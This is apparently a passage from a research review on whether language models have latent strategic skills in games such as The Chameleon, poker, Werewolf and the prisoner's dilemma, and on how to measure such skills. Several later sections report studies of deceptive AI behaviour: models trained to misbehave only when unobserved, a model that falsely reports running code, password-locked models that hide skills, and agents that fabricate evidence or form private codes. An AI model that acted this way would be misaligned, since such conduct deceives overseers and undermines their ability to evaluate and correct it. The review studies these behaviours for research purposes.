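The experiments provide much less evidence about concealment. To choose a good clue, a non-chameleon needs to estimate what the chameleon would guess after hearing it. Sobotka and colleagues did not probe for that estimate, so we can't tell from their study whether the models have it when they say "Whopper".

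### When models can reason first

The prompts in these games told the models to reply with only their move. Writing out reasoning first might let a model do the missing calculation. Sobotka and colleagues tested this with three closed models: GPT-5.4 mini without written reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with it. Because the models are closed, the results cover only what they wrote and the moves they made.

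Like the best open-weight models, GPT-5.4 mini stated beliefs that became less accurate as the number of steps increased, and it had a letter bias, though toward B. Its beliefs were about as accurate as theirs, or slightly more so. But in two-action games its moves were largely consistent with its beliefs, and best-responding to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the figure was 28.1%, so this skill seems to have limits that appear even in slightly larger games.

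The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every task. They identified the opponent's type more accurately in the two-step version than in the one-step version, probably because they could now use the extra evidence from the round colours. They had little or no letter bias, and their beliefs drifted from Bayesian updating more slowly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stated its belief about the opponent in its reasoning before choosing. The paper compares payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it does not show how much of the belief-action gap remains in the other two models.

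Reasoning can improve a model's choices without improving its estimate of the situation. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss 20B navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. They decoded the model's belief with a probe and measured how much value its move lost compared with the best move under that belief. Reasoning cut the loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded belief about the model's position became less precise. The measure is rough because the researchers inferred the value of each position from the model's own choices. Those values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

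*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tracks a model's beliefs and choices as it reasons. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played 50 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each of five fixed opponents. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked who the opponent was and what it would do. The table compares the model's answers before any reasoning with those at the end.

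| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Plays at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until betrayed, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the model's last move) | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

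When the model faced the opponent that always defects, it had already identified its opponent before it began to reason, but it gave the best move a probability of only 34%. By the end of the reasoning, that probability had risen to 94%, which looks very much like the belief-action gap closing.

But reasoning also made the model defect more against every type of opponent, and defecting is usually the best reply to the first four. It played well against the random opponent while rarely identifying it. Defecting more made its play worse against tit-for-tat, where cooperating works better. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying a tit-for-tat opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning.

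## Do prompts, steering and training improve play in other games?

The DeepSeek model's extra defection looked like better play against every opponent except tit-for-tat. A change in play is easy to mistake for an improvement, especially when the experiment doesn't count points or uses only one opponent. Researchers have steered, prompted and trained open-weight models in many games besides The Chameleon. Most interventions changed how the models played, but fewer improved their play. When play did improve, it is often hard to tell whether the intervention brought out a skill the model already had or gave it a new one.

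### Steering towards generosity and cooperation

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B in six classic games. They built their vectors much as Karabag and colleagues did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas, and Qwen answered each one under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. Sun and Zhang added the resulting vector at layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers.

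In the Dictator Game, one player divides $100 and the other has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 when steered toward altruism at a strength of 3. Its offers also rose in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can refuse and leave both with nothing. Steering away from altruism had little effect, and beyond a strength of −2 it made these offers more generous again.

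The Dictator Game can't reveal strategic skill, because the other player makes no decisions. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, so giving $55 isn't better play than giving $15. Offers in the Ultimatum Game can reveal skill, because the best offer is the smallest one that the other player will accept. But a more generous offer could raise or lower the model's earnings, and Sun and Zhang measured only the offers.

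They also found that steering can change a model's words and choices by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic or forgiving each reply was. In a game where the player compensates someone for an earlier loss, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only half. In the Trust Game, a player sends money to a partner, the money triples, and the partner decides how much to return. After the partner betrayed the model, steering towards forgiveness made its replies sound more forgiving but made it send less, often around $30. The model described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence. Sending less to someone who has cheated may well be sensible, so neither the rating nor the choice shows whether the model played better.

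Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, used a sparse autoencoder to find steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of directions, called features. Many features respond to a single recognisable concept. The game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which "green" meant cooperate and "blue" meant defect. Chojnacki put each of the 64 possible three-round histories into the prompt and recorded the probability that the model would defect in the fourth round.

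Without steering, Llama 3 8B defected about 70% of the time. Using a feature for good and bad faith to steer it towards good faith lowered this to 47%, a drop of about 23 points, and steering the other way raised it to 75%. The abstract reports that the feature "lowers the average defection probability by 28 percentage points", which is the gap between the two steered rates. In Gemma 2B, a feature for sacrifice had a larger effect, with 22% defection in one direction and 69% in the other, compared with about 55% by default.

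Chojnacki found these features in a search that tested 2,339 features in Gemma 2B, using almost 300,000 simulated decisions, and ran similar searches in two other models. The features for the words "green" and "blue" also shifted the choice strongly, as expected, because they make one of the two answers more likely whatever it means. A feature for trust, which ought to matter in this game, barely changed the choice (47% against 50%). With thousands of candidates, some features will probably have a large effect for reasons unrelated to their labels.

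### Why more cooperation is not more skill

Skill in a repeated prisoner's dilemma means cooperating with players who will reciprocate and defecting against those who won't. A steering vector that raises cooperation with every opponent changes a model's disposition without improving this skill.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The player cooperates with probability $c$ in every round, whatever has happened before. Against an opponent that always defects, it earns $1-c$ points per round on average. Tit-for-tat copies the player's last move, so it also cooperates with probability $c$, and the player earns

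$$3c^2+5c(1-c)+(1-c)^2.$$

The table applies this to the 70% and 47% defection rates of Llama 3 8B.

| Opponent | Points per round at 70% defection | Points per round at 47% defection | Best possible in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.81 | 2.31 | 3 |

The same change raises the player's score by 0.50 points per round against tit-for-tat and lowers it by 0.23 against the defector. An experimenter who tested only tit-for-tat would report a clear improvement. A skilled player would score close to the values in the last column against both opponents, by cooperating more with tit-for-tat and less with the defector.

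Chojnacki's results look like a change of disposition. The good-faith feature changed the probability of defection almost monotonically with steering strength for each of the 64 histories, whatever the opponent had done. Such a uniform shift is poor evidence that the model had an unused ability to choose when to cooperate. It may still suit Chojnacki's proposed use of the method, which is to make agents act on human values.

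Sun and Zhang also steered the model's beliefs about other players, which are closer to strategic skill. They built separate vectors for how altruistic or forgiving the model expects others to be. These vectors changed its predictions about other players more, and more consistently in the intended direction, than the vectors for its own conduct did. So the model seems to represent its own generosity partly separately from other players' generosity, which a strategic player would need to do. But the steering only made its predictions more optimistic or pessimistic, and the experiment doesn't show that they became more accurate.

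In *Steering LLMs for Multi-agent Decision-making using Representation Learning*, Huh and Mohapatra tried to improve performance directly. They learned their steering representations from records of play instead of from contrasting prompts, and tested them on γ-Bench, a suite of cooperative, competitive and mixed games. They report consistent improvements in social and strategic performance across several families of open models. Performance is a more relevant measure than a change in generosity, but the source of the skill is harder to identify here. The Chameleon vector contained only the contrast between cryptic and revealing clues, while a representation fitted to many games could itself contain something about how to play them, just as a trained probe can contain more than the model computed.

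### Telling a model how its opponent plays

Exploiting an opponent requires working out how it plays and finding a good reply. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) partly separated these two abilities by telling some models how their opponent plays.

The games are two-player card games with betting, which a program generates from random seeds. In one, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and may peek at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of paying a chip. Because the games are new, a model can't have memorised how to play them, as it might have for ordinary poker. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 games. Each match was a single deal, and the models remembered nothing from earlier matches.

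Three models then wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, as programs for other models to play against. A player's prompt included the program and a plain description of it in the disclosed condition, but neither in the hidden condition. The descriptions were clear enough for independent readers to predict the moves of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs correctly in all 755 situations sampled.

For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the best and worst possible replies to each program and used them to define

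$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{model's payoff}-\text{worst reply's payoff}}{\text{best reply's payoff}-\text{worst reply's payoff}}.$$

The table gives the efficiency of each model. Gemma and Llama are the open-weight models.

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | not played |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
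| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | not played |

Values above 1 come from sampling error. An efficiency of 0.5 is halfway between the worst and best replies, but random play would not necessarily score 0.5.

Gemma 4 31B exploited the disclosed programs almost perfectly, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.09. The prompt described how the opponent played but not how to reply, so Gemma must have found the replies itself. This is good evidence that at least one open-weight model can do this step, which Sobotka and colleagues had to leave to an outside calculation. Gemma did not play the hidden condition, so it is less clear that it needs help to show this skill.

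Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the Llama that Karabag and colleagues steered, did no better when it was shown the program than when it wasn't. This fits the earlier finding that stating the decoded belief in the prompt didn't reliably raise payoffs. If Llama's only problem had been a lack of information about its opponent, disclosure should have helped. But the 95% interval for its result with the program hidden runs from 0.24 to 0.79, wide enough to allow a sizeable gain or loss from disclosure. Over a larger set of deals, disclosure raised its result by 0.45 chips per game, with an interval from −0.55 to 1.53. Shadarevian and colleagues found no evidence that disclosure helps strong and weak models differently.

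The hidden condition is also a poor test of whether a model can work out an opponent's strategy. In a single deal, a model sees only a few of the other player's moves, so even an excellent reasoner could do little more than guess. The two closed models' fall from about 1 to 0.8 or 0.7 therefore reflects a lack of information at least as much as a lack of skill. Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a model could learn an opponent's strategy over repeated deals.

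*GENSTRAT* also shows that an open-weight model's results depend heavily on its age. In the main tournament, Llama 3.3 70B came last, 2.6 chips per game behind Gemma 4 31B, a newer model with less than half as many parameters. Gemma finished close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the closed models that Karabag and colleagues tested. Default play in these games improved so much between the two open models that a claim based on Llama may not hold for its successors.

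### Reasoning and rules before the move

Higher reasoning effort usually helps models in the *GENSTRAT* games, though the evidence comes only from closed models. Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in four model families on the same deals. All four won more chips with high effort, with gains ranging from 0.06 chips per game for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro was statistically significant, and it came from just three games.

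A language model also scored 9,778 of the players' written explanations for three kinds of reasoning. Reasoning about one's own cards was correlated with higher winnings in games where private information mattered most, and planning ahead was correlated with higher winnings in games where a good move depends on later events. Reasoning about the opponent was not correlated with higher winnings. These correlations may not be causal, since a player may simply write more about its hand when the hand is strong. Still, the gains from reasoning in these games may come mainly from better planning and card evaluation, and little from reading other players.

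*Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (2025) gave models reasoning prompts for Who is the Spy, a version of Undercover that is close to The Chameleon. The prompt for judging improved the models' judgements. The prompt for the spy made the other players more likely to vote for the wrong person but did not significantly raise the spy's win rate, so measuring only wrong votes would have made the prompt look like a success.

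Some prompts supply expert guidance as well as time to think. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) observed that language models know a great deal about poker but play it badly. In their system, a program selects the relevant rules at each decision from a library written by human experts, and limits the model to reasonable actions. The combined system was competitive with systems that had taken millions of core-hours of computing to build, even though the model received no training for the game.

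Playing well with such a library doesn't show that a model had the skill all along, because much of the strategy is in the rules. But Li and colleagues also found that the rules alone don't make a strong player, so the model must add something when it chooses among the remaining actions. That could be real strategic judgement that bad moves usually hide, but it wouldn't show that the model has the full skill, just as a novice who picks well from a grandmaster's shortlist hasn't shown a grandmaster's skill.

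### Self-play

Training a model on correct moves teaches it how to play. *SpinGPT* (2025) trained a language model on a dataset of poker hands and then on decisions from a solver, a program that computes near-optimal play. If such a model plays well, the obvious explanation is that it learned from the solver.

Self-play gives the model less help, because it plays against copies of itself and learns only who won. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a negotiation game. After each game, training makes what the winner wrote more likely and what the loser wrote less likely. The size of the change depends on $R-b$, where $R$ is the player's result and $b$ is a running average of results for that role in that game. Subtracting the average adjusts for some roles being easier to win from. Without this adjustment, the models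 stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 updates.

Training lasted 400 updates with 128 samples each, or about 51,000 samples. The table shows how often the resulting model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The starting model, Qwen3 4B Base, had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The last column shows results for an instruction-tuned model without *SPIRAL*'s game training.

| Game | Starting model | After self-play | Instruction-tuned model |
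|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (in training) | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| Kuhn Poker (in training) | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Simple Negotiation (in training) | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Snake | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Average | 18.7% | 59.5% | 57.6% |

The rise from 18.7% to 59.5% is large, and nearly two thirds of it comes from games that the model never practised. But the starting model was worse than a player who moves at random, who would win 24.5% of the tic-tac-toe games and 31.3% of the poker. It probably often failed to produce a sensible legal move. That would also explain why training on tic-tac-toe alone raised its win rate at Pig Dice, a dice game, from 0.2% to 97.6%, since tic-tac-toe can hardly have taught it dice strategy.

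Self-play beat the instruction-tuned model, which is a fairer comparison, by only two percentage points on average. On the three training games, the instruction-tuned model was two points ahead because it negotiated better. So ordinary instruction tuning also provides most of what self-play added. This doesn't prove that the skill was latent in the starting model, since instruction tuning is itself a lot of training.

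Liu and colleagues were more interested in reasoning outside games, where the gains follow a similar pattern. Self-play raised Qwen3 4B Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Models that had already had further training gained much less from self-play. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, while Octothinker 8B, a base model that started at a similar level, went from 25.8% to 33.8%. Self-play may therefore partly repeat what that further training has already done.

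The models showed one sign of a specific strategic improvement. They compared expected payoffs more often as training went on, and by the end they did so in 78% of the sampled games. In one poker hand, a model holding a jack, the lowest card, worked out that calling a bet would lose two chips while folding would lose one, and folded. Llama often seemed to get this comparison wrong in Sobotka and colleagues' two-action games. The starting model's training text surely included many such calculations. Self-play could have taught the model to make them correctly, or only to make them when playing a game, and the rising frequency is consistent with both.

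*SPIRAL* also suggests that a model's win rate against its training partner can overstate its general improvement. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games against that opponent after 16 updates and 62.5% after 384, yet it improved less on the wider tests than the self-play model did. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses.

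*Stratagem* (2026), a successor, argues that a win or loss is too crude a signal because it rewards all of the winner's habits, including those that aren't useful elsewhere. It gives more weight to games whose reasoning looks transferable, and reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. These gains make games useful for training, but they don't show whether models become better strategists.

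Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's explanations of its strategy more than the strategy itself. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) trained models for poker in two stages. Their reasoning became more like a professional's, but their game-theoretic calculations remained inadequate, so the researchers connected them to a solver. Judging the training by the models' explanations would have been misleading, just as it would have been to judge Sun and Zhang's forgiving model by its replies.

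### Training in hidden-role games

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a text version of Among Us in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the players talk and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter.

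The researchers trained RWKV, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without training, it and a 7-billion-parameter version both won fewer than 20% of games as the crewmates. Rewarding the smaller model for winning raised its win rate considerably, but the crewmates still couldn't identify the imposter. A model that could identify the imposter before this training soon lost the ability and voted for everyone with equal probability. The crewmates were presumably winning more by finishing their tasks.

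To fix this, Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. One, for listening, told the model who the imposter was and trained it to give that answer. The other, for speaking, rewarded a message by how much it helped the other crewmates. If $B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter after a message, and $B_{t'}$ is the sum before it, the reward is

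$$r=B_t-B_{t'}.$$

With both signals, the crewmates won twice as often as with training on wins alone. Their win rate settled between 51% and 56%, even against imposters that had trained to beat them. Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning came from the listening signal, which clearly teaches the model because it uses the right answers. The crewmates also learned to accuse people and cite evidence, some of which they made up. Crewmates have no secret to protect, so this reward trains them only to inform their teammates, while a good Chameleon clue must also protect the secret.

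When all the crewmates were trained together, they learned a shortcut to winning. They stayed silent in the discussion, so that only the imposter spoke, and then voted out whoever had spoken. This gave them an almost perfect win rate at first, although an imposter who knew about the convention could have beaten it by saying nothing. The theory of The Chameleon rules out this kind of private code by assuming that the chameleon knows the team's plan. Sarkar and colleagues prevented the code by keeping one crewmate's parameters fixed, so that the others had to work with a partner who didn't know it.

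Werewolf relies more on concealment. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on about 3,200 samples. They had the same model play every role and rewarded the winning side. Using the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

Parts of this procedure could have taught the model how to play. Before self-play, it learned from games between human experts. During self-play, GPT-5 checked each turn for natural language, reasoning and format, and turns that failed earned no reward. Jiang and colleagues needed these measures because training collapsed without them. One side always wins in Werewolf, even if everyone plays badly, so the winners would be rewarded even for nonsense.

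They also report that, as a werewolf, the trained model hid its identity in 59% of interactions when it survived to the end, compared with 35% when it was voted out earlier. This suggests that concealment helps a werewolf survive, though a werewolf already under suspicion may also have fewer chances to pose as a villager. The comparison doesn't show that training increased concealment, because both groups played with the same trained model.

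Win rates in Werewolf also depend heavily on the role. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) trained its agents with one pass through 3,000 speaking turns from 500 self-play games, after which they won 84% of games as werewolves but only 34% as villagers. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) has a better design for comparing models before and after training. It paired games with the same set-up and opponents, and people assessed them without knowing which model had played. Both games in a pair had to contain valid output throughout, so the trained model is unlikely to look better just because it follows the format. But both models played only the good side, so the comparison covers deduction and persuasion but not hiding.

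The training study closest to The Chameleon is *GIFT*, in which Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on Who's the Spy. Each player gives two descriptions and then votes. The models practised against Qwen3 14B, and the researchers tested them in 100 rounds against Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested models trained on other tasks.

| Training | Success at Who's the Spy, 1.5B model | Success at Who's the Spy, 7B model |
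|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 25% |
| Mathematics | 9% | 18% |
| Payoff-table games | 14% | 27% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21% | 33% |
| Who's the Spy | 33% | 37% |
| All four, with separate updates for each | 41% | 42% |

Training on the game itself raised the 7B model's success rate from 25% to 37%, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 15. Training on tic-tac-toe helped nearly as much, and 100 rounds are too few to show whether the two differ. The smaller model gained much more, but most of its gain also appeared after training on tic-tac-toe.

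Tic-tac-toe involves no words, secrets or deception, so training on it can't have taught either model how to describe a word without giving it away. If the gain is real, it must come from abilities the model already had or from something very general, such as keeping to the rules over several turns. The 1.5B model succeeded in only 2% of rounds before training, so its gain is more likely to come from something general. The 7B model was already playing passably, so part of its gain could come from using existing skills better. The success rate isn't enough to identify those skills, because a player can improve at this game by giving vaguer descriptions, reading other people's descriptions more carefully or voting better.

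## How can a latent capability be defined and measured?

Default scores don't show whether a skill is latent or absent, because a model may do badly in either case. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that improvement after training doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since accuracy can rise in both.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is using it in a particular situation. A pianist with a sprained wrist performs badly but is as competent as before. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to neural networks. Language models did poorly on several tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, until researchers prompted them to reason step by step, which greatly improved the results. Park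 and colleagues infer from this example that the models were competent all along. But written reasoning also gives a model more computation before it answers, so the models may have been unable to answer correctly without it.

### A skill that existed before prompts could show it

Park and colleagues' own experiment gives cleaner evidence. They trained small image generators on pictures of coloured circles, each paired with a request specifying the circle's colour and size. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. At intervals during training, they asked the generators for small blue circles and used a separate classifier to check the results.

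Ordinary requests began to work after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs and never worked in the others. The researchers tried two interventions. One added or subtracted the component for a concept such as blue inside the model, much like steering. The other exaggerated the colour in the request, for instance by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both interventions worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

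Neither intervention worked before that point, so the interventions alone can't explain the later success. The model must have acquired something by step 6,000 that ordinary requests didn't yet bring out. Karabag and colleagues could not make this comparison for The Chameleon because they steered only finished models.

Park and colleagues also found roughly what was missing. They took the component that translates requests into internal signals from the fully trained model, which did respond to ordinary requests, and put it into earlier versions. Ordinary requests then worked from about the same point in training at which the interventions had begun to work. So the model had learned to combine colour and size before it learned to connect that ability to the request.

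Vague training labels made the delay worse. In a version with triangles, the researchers hid the word "red" in half of the labels for red triangles and later asked for blue triangles. Exaggerated requests worked in all five runs after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of them after 2,000. In a more realistic test with photographs of celebrities, the model never learned to produce women with hats on request, even after two million steps, although interventions inside the model could produce them from about 500,000 steps.

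These are simple skills with one clear right answer, and the experimenters knew in advance which concepts to manipulate. Judging how much a listener can learn from a clue is much harder than making a small circle blue. Park and colleagues only hypothesise that generative models in general have hidden capabilities.

Some evidence from language models suggests that the difference between having a skill and lacking it is real. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) covers five sizes of Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. Certain skills appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which earlier words to draw on for the task. Earlier work had found that models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed it entirely, depending on the starting point.

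### What counts as trying?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a conditional account. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. This fits how we talk about people. We say a swimmer sitting on the beach can swim, because she would swim if she tried.

Conditional accounts of human ability say that a person can do something if he would succeed if he tried. Philosophers have a standard objection: someone with a severe phobia might easily pick up a spider if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can do it. It is hard to say what trying would be for a language model. If it means responding to a request, then the models in The Chameleon did try, and by that definition they lacked the skill, because they gave obvious clues after reading two warnings about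 them.

A useful definition of latent capability has to limit what an experimenter may do to elicit a skill. Suppose we say that a model tries when an experimenter has done whatever gets the best result out of it, including training. Then nearly every skill is latent, and the only absent skills are those that no training could produce. A network with random parameters can't play chess, but chess would count as one of its latent skills because enough training would teach it to play.

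Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, builds a budget into the definition. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be all the ways of deciding that a system's information and tools make possible, and let $c(d)$ be the cost of carrying out one of them, $d$, in time, text or memory. With a budget of $s$, the system can actually use only

$$\mathcal{F}_s=\{d\in\mathcal{D}: c(d)\le s\}.$$

More reasoning can enlarge $\mathcal{F}_s$ but not $\mathcal{D}$. If two situations look identical to the system but call for opposite answers, more reasoning can't raise its accuracy on the pair above 50%, though new evidence might. This is a good reason to count extra thinking time as elicitation and a web search as something else. An upgrade can also enlarge $\mathcal{D}$ while causing a useful old method to exceed the same budget, so a system can perform worse in practice even though it is more capable in principle.

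Liu's budget covers what a system spends while it works on a task. Training changes the system itself, so it needs its own limit.

### How few parameters are enough?

One possible limit on training is the number of parameters it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the performance gap between a model before fine-tuning and the same model fully fine-tuned closes as that number grows. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Both are tiny fractions of a model with billions of parameters. The results fit a logistic curve, which rises smoothly in an S shape, so there is no obvious point at which elicitation ends and teaching begins.

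Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number lower still. A language model's layers consist largely of matrices of parameters. For each matrix $W$, their method keeps the original numbers and adds a change built from a few trainable ones:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_i v_iP_i\Bigr)V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share.

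Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% with 13 such numbers and to 95% with 120. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little space to write out a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers.

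Part of the gain may have a more trivial cause, such as the prompt or the answer format. The same paper includes another group's evaluation, in which the untrained model already scored 88% on GSM8K, so such details could account for up to 12 of the 15 points. On a wider set of six tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55%. The starting scores here also come from the other group, so differences in testing could explain some of this gain too.

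A fixed limit on trained parameters would also affect models unequally. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best scores. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models of similar performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training. With a limit of 13 parameters, the same skill could count as latent in Qwen and absent in Llama just because of such differences.

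Comparing a model with controls avoids choosing one number for every model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used controls to look for hidden tendencies. They trained five versions of Qwen3 8B to misbehave only when the prompt said that nobody would review the answer. One version stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls.

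The researchers then trained each model on open examples of its bad behaviour, but let only a random fraction $p$ of the parameters change. With $p$ at 5%, all five models learned their own hidden behaviour faster than their controls. No model learned anything when too few parameters could change. When too many could, the controls caught up, which shows in practice why the intervention needs a limit.

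For some comparisons, Kane and colleagues divided the score for a behaviour after limited training, $e_p$, by the score after training without the limit, $e_1$:

$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

Qwen3.6 35B sometimes falsely reports that it has run a piece of code. After training on 5% of the adjustable parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for these false reports and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered the false reports, but none that triggered the other two behaviours.

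However, the method measures tendencies rather than skills, as a result for Gemma 3 27B shows. Gemma, which is known to sound distressed in long conversations, needed only 5% of the adjustable parameters to learn open distress. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek, although it can certainly write Greek. If we had used the same test to look for latent skills, we might have concluded that Gemma couldn't write Greek. Likewise, a model that never conceals by default might need a good deal of training to start, even if it knows how.

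A tight limit can also hide skills in other ways. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained language models to hide skills unless they received a password, then tried to bring the skills out without it. Fine-tuning worked best and steering was not effective, so a model may still have a skill that steering fails to bring out.

### How much does the model have to learn?

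A more direct limit is how much the model learns from its training examples. Donoway and colleagues measure this in bits, as excess description length (EDL). Sobotka and colleagues used a similar message-length check for their probes, but EDL measures learning by the language model itself.

If a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, the answer costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 2 bits at a probability of 1/4, 1 bit at 1/2, and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain. This cost is the loss that ordinary training tries to reduce. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, measured just before the model learns from it, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. Then

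$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

The sum is the model's total loss on the answers while it was still learning. The second term is the total loss it would have on the same number of new answers after training. The difference is large if the model assigned low probability to many correct answers before it learned to predict them.

Both terms are easy to measure. The experimenter adds up the loss during the first pass through the data, then computes the loss on a held-out set after training. Additional passes change the final model but not the first term.

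If the "correct" answers are coin tosses, each takes 1 bit to encode before training, and new ones still take 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL is about zero even if the model has memorised the whole training set. The EDL is also near zero for a model that already did the task well. A low EDL is therefore evidence of a latent skill only if performance improved a lot.

Suppose two models start at chance on questions with four possible answers, a loss of 2 bits per question. The loss falls evenly to zero over 10 examples for one model and 1,000 for the other. With enough data, both end up with perfect scores, but their total EDL is about 10 bits and 1,000 bits respectively. The table shows the EDL per training example for training sets of different sizes.

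| Training examples | Model that needs 10 | Model that needs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 1 bit |
| 10,000 | 0.001 bits | 0.1 bits |

With 100 examples, the two models have the same EDL per example, although only the first has learned the task. The trend distinguishes them. In the first column, EDL per example falls throughout, which is Donoway and colleagues' signature of eliciting. In the second, it rises before it falls, which is their signature of teaching.

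The example also shows that the signatures differ only in degree. The fast learner would have shown a rising phase too if we had tried training sets of between 1 and 10 examples, but an experimenter who starts with larger sets will miss it.

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain why the two cases should differ. A task may have several separate parts, and a learner may need to see an example of each. If the examples arrive at random, covering 16 parts takes about 54 examples on average. Until then the learner keeps meeting things it can't predict, and the benefit of each new example grows as full coverage approaches, which is the pattern expected from teaching.

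Eliciting is more like choosing from a short list. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". It can give either answer, and one example shows which kind is wanted. If a learner considers eight rules equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes", seeing "yes" provides $\log_2 8=3$ bits, enough to identify the rule.

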